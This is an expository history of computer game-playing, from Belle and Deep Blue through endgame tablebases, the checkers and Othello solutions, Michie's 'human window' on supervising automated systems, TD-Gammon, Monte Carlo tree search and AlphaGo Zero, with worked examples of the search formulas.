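In the first experiment, the four-ply version beat the three-ply version 16–4, and the five-ply version beat the four-ply version 14.5–5.5. Monroe Newborn, who organised computer chess tournaments, had proposed that doubling a program's speed adds about 100 rating points. If each extra ply takes 5.5 times the work, it is equivalent to about two and a half doublings, or 250 points. The two estimates therefore agree well.

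These results agree more closely than the data can support. By the formula Heinz uses, a score of 14.5 out of 20 is compatible with a true gap of about 20 to 430 rating points. He concluded that none of the published self-play experiments had enough games to measure the gains reliably, and that detecting diminishing returns would take at least 1,000 games per match. Teams with other chess programs had also found gains of roughly 200 points a ply, so the general size of the effect is hard to dismiss. It was less clear whether the gains shrink with depth. The first Belle experiment showed no sign that they do, and the second showed only a slight one. Heinz's own matches with the commercial program Fritz 6, each of at least 1,050 games, did show the gains shrinking, from 169 points for going from six plies to seven to 84 for going from eleven to twelve.

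Self-play may also overstate how much deeper search helps against a person or a different program, because two copies of one program share the same blind spots.

Thompson later recalled that, by rough calculations from the early 1980s, a machine that searched about 12 or 13 plies would be in contention for the world title.

### Deep Blue's chips and search

Feng-hsiung Hsu began building chess hardware at Carnegie Mellon University in the mid-1980s. One of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*). In 1988, his team's Deep Thought became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Kasparov beat it easily in October 1989, but that December it beat Levy 4–0. Part of the team moved to IBM and built Deep Blue. The 1997 magazine article *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry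 Kasparov* puts the overall speedup at a factor of 4,000, starting from 50,000 positions a second.

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, three of Deep Blue's designers, described the machine in detail in *Deep Blue* (2001). The 1997 version had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chess chips, each chip able to examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. One processor searched the first few plies and passed the resulting positions to the others, which searched a few more plies and passed their positions to the chips. The chips usually searched the last four or five plies and then ran a quiescence search. During the 1997 match, searches of more than a minute averaged 126 million positions a second.

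Much of this work was redundant. Alpha-beta works best when the program finishes searching one move before starting the next, because it can use the result to decide what to skip. Processors that search several moves at once start without that information. Campbell and colleagues estimated the efficiency of the full system at about 8% in tactical positions and 12% in quiet ones, so the 480 chips searched about as effectively as 40 to 60 perfectly coordinated ones.

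In three minutes Deep Blue searched every line to an average of 12.2 plies. The designers used this full-width search to guard against simple errors and didn't let the program discard moves because they looked bad. They could have extended it by about two plies, but they used that computing time to follow forcing lines much deeper. An opponent in a correspondence match had outcalculated Deep Thought, and the designers expected Kasparov to do the same.

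Deep Blue kept a running credit for each side to decide which lines to extend. A forced move, meaning one clearly better than the alternatives, added a fraction of a ply to its side's credit. When a side's credit rose above two plies, the program searched that line further. A credit of 2.5 gave one extra ply and a credit of 3.25 gave two. The program then deducted the same amount from the other side's credit, because otherwise the search might never end. Single forced replies are common and usually harmless, so the threshold limited extensions to lines with a series of them. In a position from the second game of the 1997 match, a smaller version of the machine with a nominal depth of 12 plies searched some lines to an estimated 29 to 39 plies.

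The designers justified these extensions by saying that strong players calculate well beyond the reach of any uniform search. De Groot's grandmasters did not calculate that far, reaching only 6.8 plies, but he had given them an ordinary middlegame position with many reasonable moves. In a forcing line, most steps have only one sensible move, so a person can look far ahead with little effort.

### An evaluation function with 8,000 features

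Shannon's illustrative formula had a handful of terms, whereas Deep Blue's chips recognised about 8,000 patterns, each with a value. Some were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square, and others were more complex. The value of a rook on a file, for example, depended on whether pawns blocked the file, whether enemy pieces guarded the far end, how central the file was and how close it was to the enemy king. If a pawn in front of the rook could open the file by capturing an enemy pawn, the rook got about half the value given for an open file. Campbell and colleagues report that this detail was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

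The designers set most of the values by hand. When they used automatic tuning for the pawns that shelter the king, they found that their own values had been systematically too low and raised them. Four grandmasters, chiefly Joel Benjamin, prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions. For positions outside the book, Deep Blue used a database of 700,000 grandmaster games to give bonuses of up to half a pawn to moves that strong players had chosen. It also had databases of exact results for endgames with five or fewer pieces, but these hardly mattered against Kasparov.

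### The matches of 1996 and 1997

| | February 1996 | May 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess chips | 216 | 480 |
| Positions per second | 50 to 100 million | 100 to 200 million |
| Evaluation features | about 6,400 | over 8,000 |
| Deep Blue's score against Kasparov | 2–4 | 3.5–2.5 |

The 1996 match was tied 2–2 after four games, and Kasparov won the last two. The designers decided that the search was good enough and spent most of the next 15 months on the evaluation function, adding features to deal with weaknesses seen in the Kasparov games and test games against Benjamin. They changed little of the code that divided the search among the processors.

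In the 1997 match, Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, the next three were draws, and Deep Blue won the sixth. Kasparov suspected that a person had intervened in the second game, because some of the moves didn't look like a computer's. IBM denied it. The dispute was hard to settle by checking the computer's work, because a three-minute search at its average speed covered about 23 billion positions, too many for anyone to retrace by hand. Running the search again might not reproduce it exactly either, because small differences in timing changed how the processors divided the work.

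The designers could still correct the machine between matches and make last-minute changes to its opening book before a game. But they couldn't add features to a finished chip, and they had learned from Deep Thought's successor that software patches slowed the system down and caused new errors. These limits were manageable when they had 15 months to design new chips. During a game, knowing that the evaluation was wrong would not have helped them.

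### What the win showed

HackerNoon's *Machines that play deep blue* recounts that the victory disappointed many AI researchers, who had hoped for a machine that succeeded through general intelligence. Deep Blue could only play chess. *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess* calls it essentially a much faster version of the procedures that Turing had worked through by hand. The essay also quotes a 1989 complaint by Mikhail Donskoy, who helped program the Soviet champion Kaissa, that brute-force alpha-beta may have damaged computer chess research as much as it had raised the programs' ratings. Once brute force worked so well, few people had a reason to study how to choose moves intelligently.

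This is largely right about human thinking. Newell, Shaw and Simon had taken up chess because they expected a good chess program to need whatever people use when they think. Deep Blue examined billions of positions to find a move that a grandmaster would choose after considering a few dozen, so we can learn very little from it about how grandmasters think. But it showed that playing chess at the highest level doesn't require human-like thinking, which had been a serious open question in the 1950s.

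Others concluded more broadly that a machine with enough search can do without expert judgement, a view that Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" later made famous. The computer tournaments of the 1970s and the Belle experiments support it fairly well. Deep Blue is weaker evidence, because its designers put so much expert judgement into it. Between the two matches they doubled its speed and rebuilt its evaluation function, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. By the doubling rule, the extra speed was worth perhaps 100 rating points. Deep Blue's match score rose from 2 to 3.5 out of 6, which corresponds to about 180 rating points, but two six-game matches are far too few to measure such a difference. A fair test would need a strong program whose evaluation function used no grandmaster knowledge, and no such chess program existed in 1997.

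Raw speed didn't remain decisive for long. Campbell and colleagues acknowledged that pruning methods they had left out might have improved Deep Blue significantly. A few years after the match, while preparing for his own match against a computer, Vladimir Kramnik went through the 1997 games with Fritz on a laptop that had no chess chips. To his surprise, he thought Fritz was playing better than Deep Blue had. This was one grandmaster's impression, from analysis without a match clock.

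## 1970 to 2023: games solved by exhaustive computation, and moves experts could not explain

Deep Blue's evaluations were estimates, except in endgames with five or fewer pieces, where the machine could look up the exact result. Such databases, called tablebases, go back at least to Thomas Ströhlein's 1970 doctoral thesis in Munich, as van Emden and Vellino note in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*. Every entry in a tablebase is correct unless the program that builds it has a bug, but strong players often could not explain why the moves worked.

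### Working backwards from finished positions

Retrograde analysis works backwards from positions where the game is already over, whereas minimax looks forward from the current position. Retrograde analysis therefore doesn't need to estimate how a line will end. A game with a pile of six matches shows the method. Two players take turns removing one or two matches, and whoever takes the last match wins.

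| Matches left | Result for the player about to move | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has lost | The opponent took the last match |
| 1 or 2 | Wins in 1 turn | Can take everything |
| 3 | Loses in 2 | Has to leave 1 or 2 |
| 4 or 5 | Wins in 3 | Can leave 3 |
| 6 | Loses in 4 | Has to leave 4 or 5 |

One good move is enough to make a position a win, but a position is a loss only if every move loses.

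Ken Thompson, who co-designed Belle, applied the method to king and queen against king and rook. Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, gives the steps as Thompson explained them to him in a parked car in New Jersey. With White holding the queen, they are:

1. Generate and store every legal position with these four pieces.
2. Mark with 0 every position in which Black is in checkmate.
3. Take back one White move from each of those positions in every possible way, and mark the results with 1. White can mate in one move from there.
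4. Take back one Black move from each position marked 1. Mark the result with 2 only if all of Black's legal moves lead to a position that already has a mark.
5. Continue in the same way, alternating between White and Black, until a pass adds no new marks.

White cannot force a win from any position that is still unmarked. Captures lead to endings with fewer pieces, so programmers solve those endings first. *Can We Solve Chess One Day?* (Regan, 2010) reports that Thompson's original databases counted the moves to a mate or a winning capture, whichever came first.

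### Queen against rook

Thompson's computation took half a day on a mainframe at Bell Labs. Friedel puts the number of positions at 1.9 million, while *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) gives four million. Both figures could be right if the larger one counts each arrangement twice, once for each side to move. The longest win takes 61 plies, or 31 moves.

Chess masters already knew that the queen normally wins, and they could usually win with it against any human opponent. At a computing conference in Toronto in 1977, Thompson invited two International Masters to play the queen's side against his database: Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion. They repeatedly failed to win, although every position they faced was a win for them.

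Chess players learn to keep the king and rook together in this ending because the rook supposedly needs the king's protection. Thompson's program repeatedly separated them when that postponed defeat the longest. Berliner and Day wanted to know the strategy behind this, but the only explanation available was that the move was in the table.

Walter Browne, a grandmaster and United States champion, also failed. Friedel reports that Browne started from one of the two positions that need the full 31 moves and could not win within the fifty-move limit. Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov failed too, but their attempt shows little because it was hurried and took place in a press room. Peter Leko, then a young chess talent, failed in his first attempt against the computer while staying at Friedel's house. He worked out a winning method that night, in bed in the dark, and played it without a mistake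 the next morning.

These are one man's recollections and don't include the moves of the games, but Leko's success affects how we should interpret the others' failures. There was a method small enough for a person to learn, but Thompson's table didn't contain it in a form that anyone could read off.

### Wins that take hundreds of moves

Endings with five pieces were harder to learn. Players had long believed that a well-placed knight could draw against two bishops. Thompson's database showed that the bishops win from most positions, though some wins take 66 moves. John Roycroft, a British specialist in endgame studies, then spent months using the database to try to master the ending, but only partly succeeded.

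Results like this also led the World Chess Federation to make exceptions to the fifty-move rule for some long endings, though it restored the rule for over-the-board play in 1992. By 2010, programmers had completed the six-piece tablebases, which took up 1.2 terabytes, and were working on the seven-piece ones. In one seven-piece position, forcing a winning capture took 517 moves. The program marked this position last, in its 1,034th pass, after months of computing.

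Regan, an international master, gives an example much closer to ordinary play. In the ninth game of the 2010 world championship, Viswanathan Anand, playing White, could have reached an ending with two rooks and a pawn against Veselin Topalov's queen. The tablebase shows a forced mate for White in 99 moves. The only winning first move is a quiet king move one square sideways, and neither Regan nor his co-author understood it.

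Later in the same line, with 56 moves to go, White makes three rook moves that bring back the same position, but with Black to move. Players call this idea zugzwang, which means that a side would be fine if it didn't have to move. Regan could name the device but still had no idea why it was needed there.

For some positions, the only complete explanation of why a move wins may be the list of everything that follows it. Regan points out that the rules of chess fit on half a page and determine every entry in the tablebase, but nobody knows how to solve one hard position with much less computation than it takes to build nearly the whole table. He hoped that programmers could find compact rules covering large groups of positions.

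### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, thought the Toronto test had implications well beyond chess. Machine memory was quickly getting cheaper, and he expected engineers to build huge tables for factories, transport and defence that would list the correct action for each situation but not the reasons for it.

More calculation doesn't solve this. A program that searches ahead can print its whole analysis, but a person can't understand a tree with a million positions. Michie and Johnston estimated that a person can hold about seven items in short-term memory. They described lookup systems as too shallow and search systems as too deep. They called the narrow band between them the "human window", where a program uses only as much memory and calculation as a person could manage.

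Van Emden and Vellino restate this as two separate requirements. People should be able to carry out the program's procedure themselves, and they should be able to see the point of it.

| Program for queen against rook | Can a person carry it out? | Can a person see the point? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete table of positions and moves | Yes, as with a telephone directory | No |
| Rules of chess and a search to the end | No, the calculation is too long | Yes |
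| A series of subgoals, with a short search for each | Yes | Yes |

A subgoal might be to drive the enemy king to the edge of the board. Van Emden and Vellino list a fourth design, which starts from the table and replaces groups of similar positions with a rule.

Michie accepted that a program in the human window may perform worse than one built purely for efficiency, but he thought the loss was acceptable because computers were getting cheaper and people were not. Van Emden and Vellino argue that the middle designs may even be the cheapest, because they need neither a huge memory nor a huge calculation. They concede that this isn't true of queen against rook on real computers, since even the cheapest computers can store the whole table.

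### Power stations, steel mills and missile warnings

Wiener had worried about machines that act too fast for people to correct. Michie's operators might have enough time and still not know whether anything was wrong. Suppose an air traffic system reroutes East Coast flights to Dallas. This could be a fault, or it could be a strange but correct move, like separating the king and rook. If the supervisors ask why and the system only repeats its instruction, they have no basis for deciding whether to overrule it.

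Michie and Johnston's closest real example is a Dutch steel mill. In 1975 the Hoogovens company installed a highly automated rolling mill at IJmuiden, and output fell. Consultants found that the operators didn't fully understand how the controlling computer worked. According to van Emden and Vellino, the operators were tempted to step in when the automation was running properly, learned to stand back, and then failed to step in when they should have. Some left their control posts. The new design also enclosed the steel strip, so the operators couldn't see the steel they were supposed to be watching.

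The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station fits the argument less well. Between 100 and 200 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and a presidential commission blamed the operators' mistakes on confusion. They were confused by too much badly presented information, not by a program making a correct decision that they could not understand.

In the military example, the American missile warning system produced three false alerts within eight months in 1979 and 1980. The first came from a training tape loaded by mistake, the second from a failed chip, and the third from a test meant to reproduce the second. People cancelled all three within minutes, so human supervision worked, but a missed error could have started a war. Michie and Johnston insisted that an officer who sees a report of twenty incoming missiles must be able to ask what the report is based on.

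Michie and Johnston's general rule was that people must be able to examine a system's decisions and also refute them. They doubted that a friendlier screen would be enough, because the program has to store its knowledge in terms its users already think in, which they called a conceptual interface. Their best example was rule-based expert systems. Mycin, a medical program, could explain its conclusions when doctors asked. Another program, for diagnosing acute abdominal pain, gave no explanations, and its doctors kept using it only under pressure from their superiors. Michie and Johnston called the broader approach "soft automation" and suggested that regulators might one day refuse to certify important systems that people can't follow.

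They didn't demand this everywhere. Nobody needs to know how a scheduling program works if its schedules are good and little depends on them.

### Checkers, solved from both ends

Researchers distinguish several senses in which a game can be solved:

- In an **ultra-weakly solved** game, the result of perfect play from the start is known, but perhaps not how to achieve it.
- A **weakly solved** game also has a known strategy that achieves this result from the start.
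- In a **strongly solved** game, the result is known for every position that can arise.

Newspapers had loosely called checkers "solved" since the early 1960s, when Samuel's program beat a self-proclaimed master. In *Solving the Game of Checkers*, Schaeffer and Lake (1996) therefore distinguished between a game that the public believes is solved, as with Samuel's program, one that is practically solved because someone has built the best player in the world, and one that is provably solved.

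Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta had already built Chinook, a checkers program that could compete with the best human players. Its main rival was Marion Tinsley, who lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. He narrowly beat Chinook in 1992, withdrew from a rematch in 1994 because of illness, and died eight months later. A proof could still show that a computer can be unbeatable, even by Tinsley.

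Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues announced in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that checkers is a draw. The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions, too many to list in a table. They worked backwards, by retrograde analysis, to solve every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion, and compressed the results into 237 gigabytes. Then they searched forwards from the opening until the lines of play reached the database. This was easier because captures are compulsory in checkers and the board empties quickly.

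One program managed the forward proof and chose which positions to examine next. Other programs tried to solve those positions, first with Chinook's ordinary alpha-beta search and, if that failed, with a search designed for finding proofs. At first the manager treated any position with a high enough estimated score as a win. After finishing a rough proof this way, it raised the threshold and filled in the gaps, repeating this until the proof no longer relied on estimates. Poor estimates could therefore slow the work but could not make the final result wrong.

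The first few moves show how the proof saves work. If Black opens by moving from square 9 to square 13, White can reply 22 to 17, which forces a capture and leads to a proven draw. The programs then had to show only that White's six other replies do no better for White, without finding the exact value of each. The full proof needed only 19 of roughly 300 openings. The forward search took about 10^14 steps, or one for every five million positions in the game.

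Schaeffer and colleagues checked their computations for consistency, and parts of the work were independently verified. They also argued that a single wrong value 40 plies from the start would almost certainly not affect the final result. This is reassuring about a stray memory error, but much less so about a bug that repeats a mistake in many places. When the results were compared with published human analysis, the only errors found were in the human analysis.

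### The 2023 claim for Othello

In *Othello is Solved* (2023), Hiroki Takizawa claimed a weak solution of Othello, with perfect play again leading to a draw. Takizawa was employed at the Japanese company Preferred Networks and did much of the work under its rule allowing employees to spend a fifth of their time on their own projects.

He began with nearly three million positions that have 50 empty squares, predicted the result of each, and picked 2,587 of them. If his predictions for those were all correct, the starting position had to be a draw. To prove them, he ran a modified version of the Othello program Edax on about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. The searches covered about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, and all 2,587 predictions were correct.

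Takizawa ran most of the calculations on error-correcting memory and published the software and the results. At the speed he reports, repeating everything would take one 3-gigahertz processor core about 1,300 years. But the average subproblem would take that core less than half a minute, so an outsider can easily test a sample. A few thousand correct answers would make a widespread bug unlikely, but they wouldn't rule out one bad result in a crucial place. A single-author claim of this size deserves a full independent rerun.

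His program never loses, but it may fail to win after its opponent makes a losing mistake, because the proof did not require working out how to win from there. The checkers proof has the same gap. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, proposed an intermediate standard covering every position that can arise if at least one player makes no mistakes. He met it for Othello on a six-by-six board. He also separated the file a program needs to play from the extra information an outsider needs to verify it.

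A proof can be much smaller than these. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that chess on a five-by-five board is a draw, and a person can check the whole proof by hand.

### What a check can settle without an explanation

A chess tablebase is easy to check, but its moves may be impossible to explain. Suppose an entry gives White a win in 61 plies with White to move. At least one White move must lead to a win in 60, and none to a faster win. For an entry of 60 with Black to move, every legal move must lead to a win for White, and the longest must take 59. A short, independently written program can check the whole table this way, and a patient person can check any single entry, but neither check explains why a particular move is necessary.

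For chess endings, checking a move is better protection than having it explained. The masters in Toronto explained good defence by saying that the rook should stay near its king, and that explanation misled them. Experts would have rejected the table's moves, even though a check would have shown that they were correct. Mathematicians had a similar dispute over the four-colour theorem, which a computer helped to prove in 1976. Some distrusted a proof that people had not verified by hand, but that objection has become harder to maintain now that programs can check proofs line by line.

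But somebody has to choose the standard that a check compares answers against. The 517-move win is correct if players may continue indefinitely, but under the fifty-move rule the defender could claim a draw long before the capture. The table could therefore pass the check just described on every entry and still give the wrong result for a tournament game. You can notice this without understanding any of the 517 moves, as long as you know what the table counts as a win.

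Exact values can also leave out something people care about. Thompson told Friedel that in drawn positions his program would sometimes give away its queen for a rook, because the position was still a draw afterward. A human player would keep the queen and hope for a mistake. The program was working correctly and its table had no errors, but the table didn't record how difficult a position was to defend.

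Power stations and steel mills are harder to supervise than chess endings because nobody has a complete list of correct actions to check against. Operators also meet situations that the designers never tested, where understanding helps because it carries over to new cases, as Leko's method did from one queen ending to the next. Michie was right that a bare list of answers is a poor basis for supervision in such places, but his remedy requires more than some decisions need. Thompson computed his table in half a day, and anyone could have spent a year checking it before using it to choose a move. People have only minutes to respond to a live warning, so the most useful explanation is one they can quickly verify. For example, an officer who could see that a missile report came from a training tape would not need to know how the program had counted the missiles.

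## 1992 to 2020: programs that learn where to search, from TD-Gammon to MuZero

Tablebases and proofs give exact answers, but only for games and endings small enough to compute completely. For anything larger, a program needs an evaluation function, and for decades people designed most of it. Deep Blue's designers chose its 8,000 features. Samuel's checkers program adjusted its own weights, but Samuel had written the list of terms. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, built TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned its evaluation function by playing against itself. By 2019 programs had also learned from self-play which moves to search, and one, MuZero, planned ahead without a copy of the rules.

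### TD-Gammon

Backgammon players move their pieces according to the roll of two dice. The dice can fall in 21 distinct ways and each roll allows about 20 legal moves, which gives about 420 branches per ply. No program could search such a tree to a useful depth. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) describes how he instead used computing time before play to train a better evaluation function.

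That function was a neural network, a formula with many adjustable weights. It took the board as input and estimated each side's chances of winning. After each roll, the program scored every position it could reach and chose the best one for the side to move. It played both sides. The weights were random at first, so early games lasted hundreds or thousands of turns instead of the usual 50 or 60.

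The training method, temporal difference learning, compares successive estimates. Suppose the network gives White a 50% chance of winning, and one ply later it gives 60%. The later estimate is probably better, so the method changes the weights slightly to raise the earlier one. It also corrects the estimates for positions further back, but less strongly. If a parameter called lambda is 0.7, the correction is 0.7 times as strong one ply further back and 0.49 times as strong two plies further back. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate, and over many games the results affect estimates for positions closer and closer to the opening.

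A network given only the raw board and trained on 200,000 games played about as well as Neurogammon, which Tesauro had earlier trained on recorded expert games. He then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the input. The resulting program, TD-Gammon, was much stronger than any previous backgammon program, though it was no longer entirely self-taught.

| Version | Period | Games against top players | Net points | Points per game |
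|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1991 | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 1992 | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | by 1995 | 40 | −1 | −0.025 |

Learning doesn't account for all of this improvement, because version 2.0 had more training and also searched two plies. A few dozen games are also weak evidence of skill, because dice add luck. In 1979 the program BKG beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 (van den Herik, 2018, *Computer chess*). Yet Bill Robertie, a former world champion who tested TD-Gammon, estimated that BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points a game against world-class players.

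Experts got better evidence from rollouts. To compare two moves, a program plays each resulting position to the end thousands of times with different dice and averages the results. For 30 years nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls, such as 2-1, by moving a piece to a point where the opponent could easily hit it. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two rearmost pieces higher, and its rollouts supported the change. A few top players tried the new move in tournaments, and by 1995 the old one had almost disappeared. As with tablebases, players could check the answer without a full explanation of it, but the check was weaker because a program that misplays a type of position will also misjudge it in a rollout.

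Tesauro doubted that his method would work as well for chess or Go. Dice push a learning program into varied positions, but without chance, the program may keep playing the same narrow range of games and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. He expected games like chess and Go to need some artificial source of randomness.

### Why Go resisted alpha-beta search

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to enclose more territory than the other. They capture groups of stones by surrounding them. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* puts the number of legal moves per turn at about 200, compared with 37 in chess. By Knuth and Moore's formula, a six-ply search with perfect move ordering would examine about 16 million leaves in Go and about 100,000 in chess. Even so, Deep Blue examined 16 million chess positions in a fraction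 of a second.

So the number of moves was only part of the difficulty. Van den Herik argues that the real obstacle was evaluation, and small boards provide good evidence for his view. Go on a 9-by-9 board has fewer legal positions than chess and a similar number of moves per turn. Yet the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom pointed out in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) that chess methods had failed to produce a program that could beat experienced players on that board.

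Go positions are harder to evaluate than chess positions, where counting pieces gives a good first estimate of who is winning. Go stones are all alike, and a player with less territory may have better prospects elsewhere on the board. A stone placed early can decide a fight hundreds of moves later. Quiescence search doesn't help much, because most Go positions remain unsettled even when no capture is available. The best formulas were about as accurate as a beginner's judgment, and before 2006 the strongest programs held only a middling amateur rank.

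### Monte Carlo tree search in four steps

Bruno Bouzy, another French researcher, avoided evaluation by using rollouts. Go has no dice, so his program chose moves at random, played to the end of the game and counted the score. Averaging many playouts gives an estimate for any position, but the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of playouts. Coulom estimated in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* that getting within one percentage point takes about 10,000 playouts per move.

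Random playouts also have a fault that more of them won't cure. Suppose your move wins against 49 of the opponent's 50 replies and loses to the other one. If the playouts choose replies at random, the move will win about 98% of the time, although a competent opponent will find the refutation. Monte Carlo tree search deals with this by keeping a tree of the positions it has already visited and using the results to decide where to look next. It repeats four steps, thousands of times per move:

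1. **Selection.** Start at the current position and follow the most promising move at each step, from the point of view of whoever is to move, until you leave the stored tree.
2. **Expansion.** Add the new position to the tree.
3. **Evaluation.** Play random moves from there to the end of the game and note who won.
4. **Backup.** Return along the same path, adding one visit to each position and recording the result.

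In the example, the refutation soon has better results for the opponent than the other 49 replies, so the program selects it more often and your move's average result falls. The program can stop at any time and play the move it has visited most.

Selection has to strike a balance. If the program always follows the move with the best record, one unlucky playout can hide a good move for good. In 2006 the standard answer came from Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, who borrowed a rule from the problem of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Their method, UCT, chooses the move with the largest

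W/N + c·√(ln t / N)

where W is the number of wins after the move, N is the number of playouts that used it, t is the number of playouts from the position in all, and c sets how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus for moves with few trials. With c = 1 and 25 playouts so far:

| Move | Wins and playouts | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 14 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
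| Y | 2 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

The next playout goes to Y, despite its worse record. If Y loses again, its score drops to 1.07 and the program returns to X. Unlike Shannon's type B programs, this one never discards a move for good. If c is large enough, the values eventually converge to the minimax values, but this may take far too long to be practical.

A program also has to decide what value to pass up the tree. The average over all playouts is too pessimistic, because it includes bad moves that the program tried only for exploration. The value of the best-looking move is too optimistic, because with many moves and few trials the best-looking one is probably the luckiest. Coulom measured both errors in points of Go score. After 128 playouts, the average was typically off by 6.4 points and the best-looking move's value by 41.7. After 262,144 playouts, the errors were 1.9 and 1.5. His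 program, Crazy Stone, used a mixture of the two values. UCT uses the average, which improves as more of the visits go to the best move.

Crazy Stone won the gold medal in 9-by-9 Go at the 2006 Computer Olympiad, according to the record of Coulom's paper. It was still weaker than the free program GNU Go, winning 25% of their games with four minutes per game and 36% with sixteen. It lost many of these games to long forced sequences and won others through better judgement of the whole board. Its strengths were roughly the opposite of Deep Blue's. Coulom doubted that this kind of whole-board search would be reasonable on the full 19-by-19 board.

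It worked better than he expected. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* reports that Zen, a program using the method, reached the top 5% of ranked players on a popular Go server. In 2010 Zen beat a professional, Aoba Kaori, with a handicap of six extra stones on the board. A handicap that large means programs were still far below professional strength.

### AlphaGo and the match with Lee Sedol

DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, described its program AlphaGo in the journal *Nature* in January 2016. AlphaGo kept the four steps but used neural networks to improve two of them. A policy network suggested which moves to select, and a value network estimated who would win, so the program relied less on random playouts.

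The policy network learned from 30 million positions in games between strong players on a Go server. Given a position it had not seen, it predicted the human move 57% of the time. DeepMind then had a copy play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted the copy to win more often. The value network trained on another 30 million positions, each from a different game played by this stronger copy. Training on many positions from each game had worked badly because the positions were so similar that the network memorised the games' results. During a search, AlphaGo scored each leaf by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout.

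The network that imitated people was better at suggesting moves for the search than the copy that beat it. DeepMind's explanation was that people consider a more varied set of promising moves, while the stronger copy concentrated on a single best one. A search benefits from having alternatives to examine.

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. Lee Sedol of South Korea, who had won 18 international titles, was a much stronger opponent. AlphaGo beat him 4–1 in a five-game match in Seoul in March 2016.

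In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players normally avoid this kind of move so far from the edge because it lets the opponent take too much territory along the side. The move startled professional commentators, and one said he had taken it for a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. According to DeepMind, the policy network had put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000, but the search selected it anyway. AlphaGo won the game, and commentators came to admire the move. The win is not strong evidence that the move was good, though, because AlphaGo would probably have won with a more ordinary one too.

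Lee won the fourth game after playing an unexpected move, number 78. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote that AlphaGo made a mistake on move 79 but that its estimate of its chances of winning fell only around move 87, so for about eight moves the estimate did not reflect the mistake. Some of AlphaGo's later moves in that game looked absurd and were bad. Spectators therefore saw it make bizarre moves in both games, some excellent and some terrible, and had no reliable way to tell which were which at the time.

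### AlphaGo Zero: how search and learning improve each other

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned without human games. It began with random weights and the rules of Go. A single network with two outputs replaced AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks. The program also dropped random playouts, so the network alone evaluated new positions.

During selection, it followed the move with the largest

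Q + c·P·√N_total / (1 + N)

where Q is the average value of the positions that earlier searches reached through the move, P is the probability the network gives the move, N is the number of visits to the move, N_total is the number of visits to all moves from the position, and c again controls exploration. Take c = 1 and 35 visits in all:

| Move | Q | P | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
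| A | 0.50 | 0.6 | 30 | 0.6 × 5.92 / 31 = 0.11 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.4 × 5.92 / 6 = 0.39 | 0.84 |

The program explores B next. If B's average stays at 0.45, the program visits B nine more times before returning to A. If B's average rises, the program keeps visiting B and may end up choosing it.

The main change from UCT is P, which lets the program neglect most of Go's 200 or so moves without ruling any of them out. The original AlphaGo used the same kind of bonus, with P from the network that imitated people. With c = 1, a move like number 37, with P at 0.0001, would have a bonus before its first visit of only 0.01 after 10,000 visits to other moves and 0.1 after a million. A search can overcome a low P, but this may take a great deal of computing, and the search can miss a good move whose P is very low.

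Training used the search as a teacher. Suppose the network gives A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but by the end of the search A has 40% of the visits and B has 60%. By looking ahead, the search has found that B is better than the network's first impression. Training then changes the network so that next time it suggests something closer to 0.4 and 0.6 straight away. It also changes the network's estimate of the winner, v, towards the actual result of the game, z. The quantity to minimise, as given by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, is

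(z − v)² − Σ π·log p + a small penalty on large weights

where p is the network's probability for each move and π is that move's share of the search visits. If the network had estimated 0.1 and the player won, so that z = 1, the first term is 0.81. The second is 0.75 for the probabilities above and would fall to 0.67, its minimum, if the network matched the search exactly.

In the next round, the search starts from better suggestions and estimates, so it usually finds better moves with the same number of visits. Those moves become the new targets. The improvement depends on the search choosing better moves than the network would alone, which it does by trying out continuations and combining many estimates.

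A program that teaches itself might reinforce its own mistakes. The result of each game provides some protection, because the rules decide it regardless of what the network predicted. But results only correct mistakes that an opponent exploits, and here the opponent is another copy of the program, which may miss the same mistakes. DeepMind therefore added random noise to the network's suggestions at the start of each search. Tesauro had expected games without dice to need this sort of artificial randomness.

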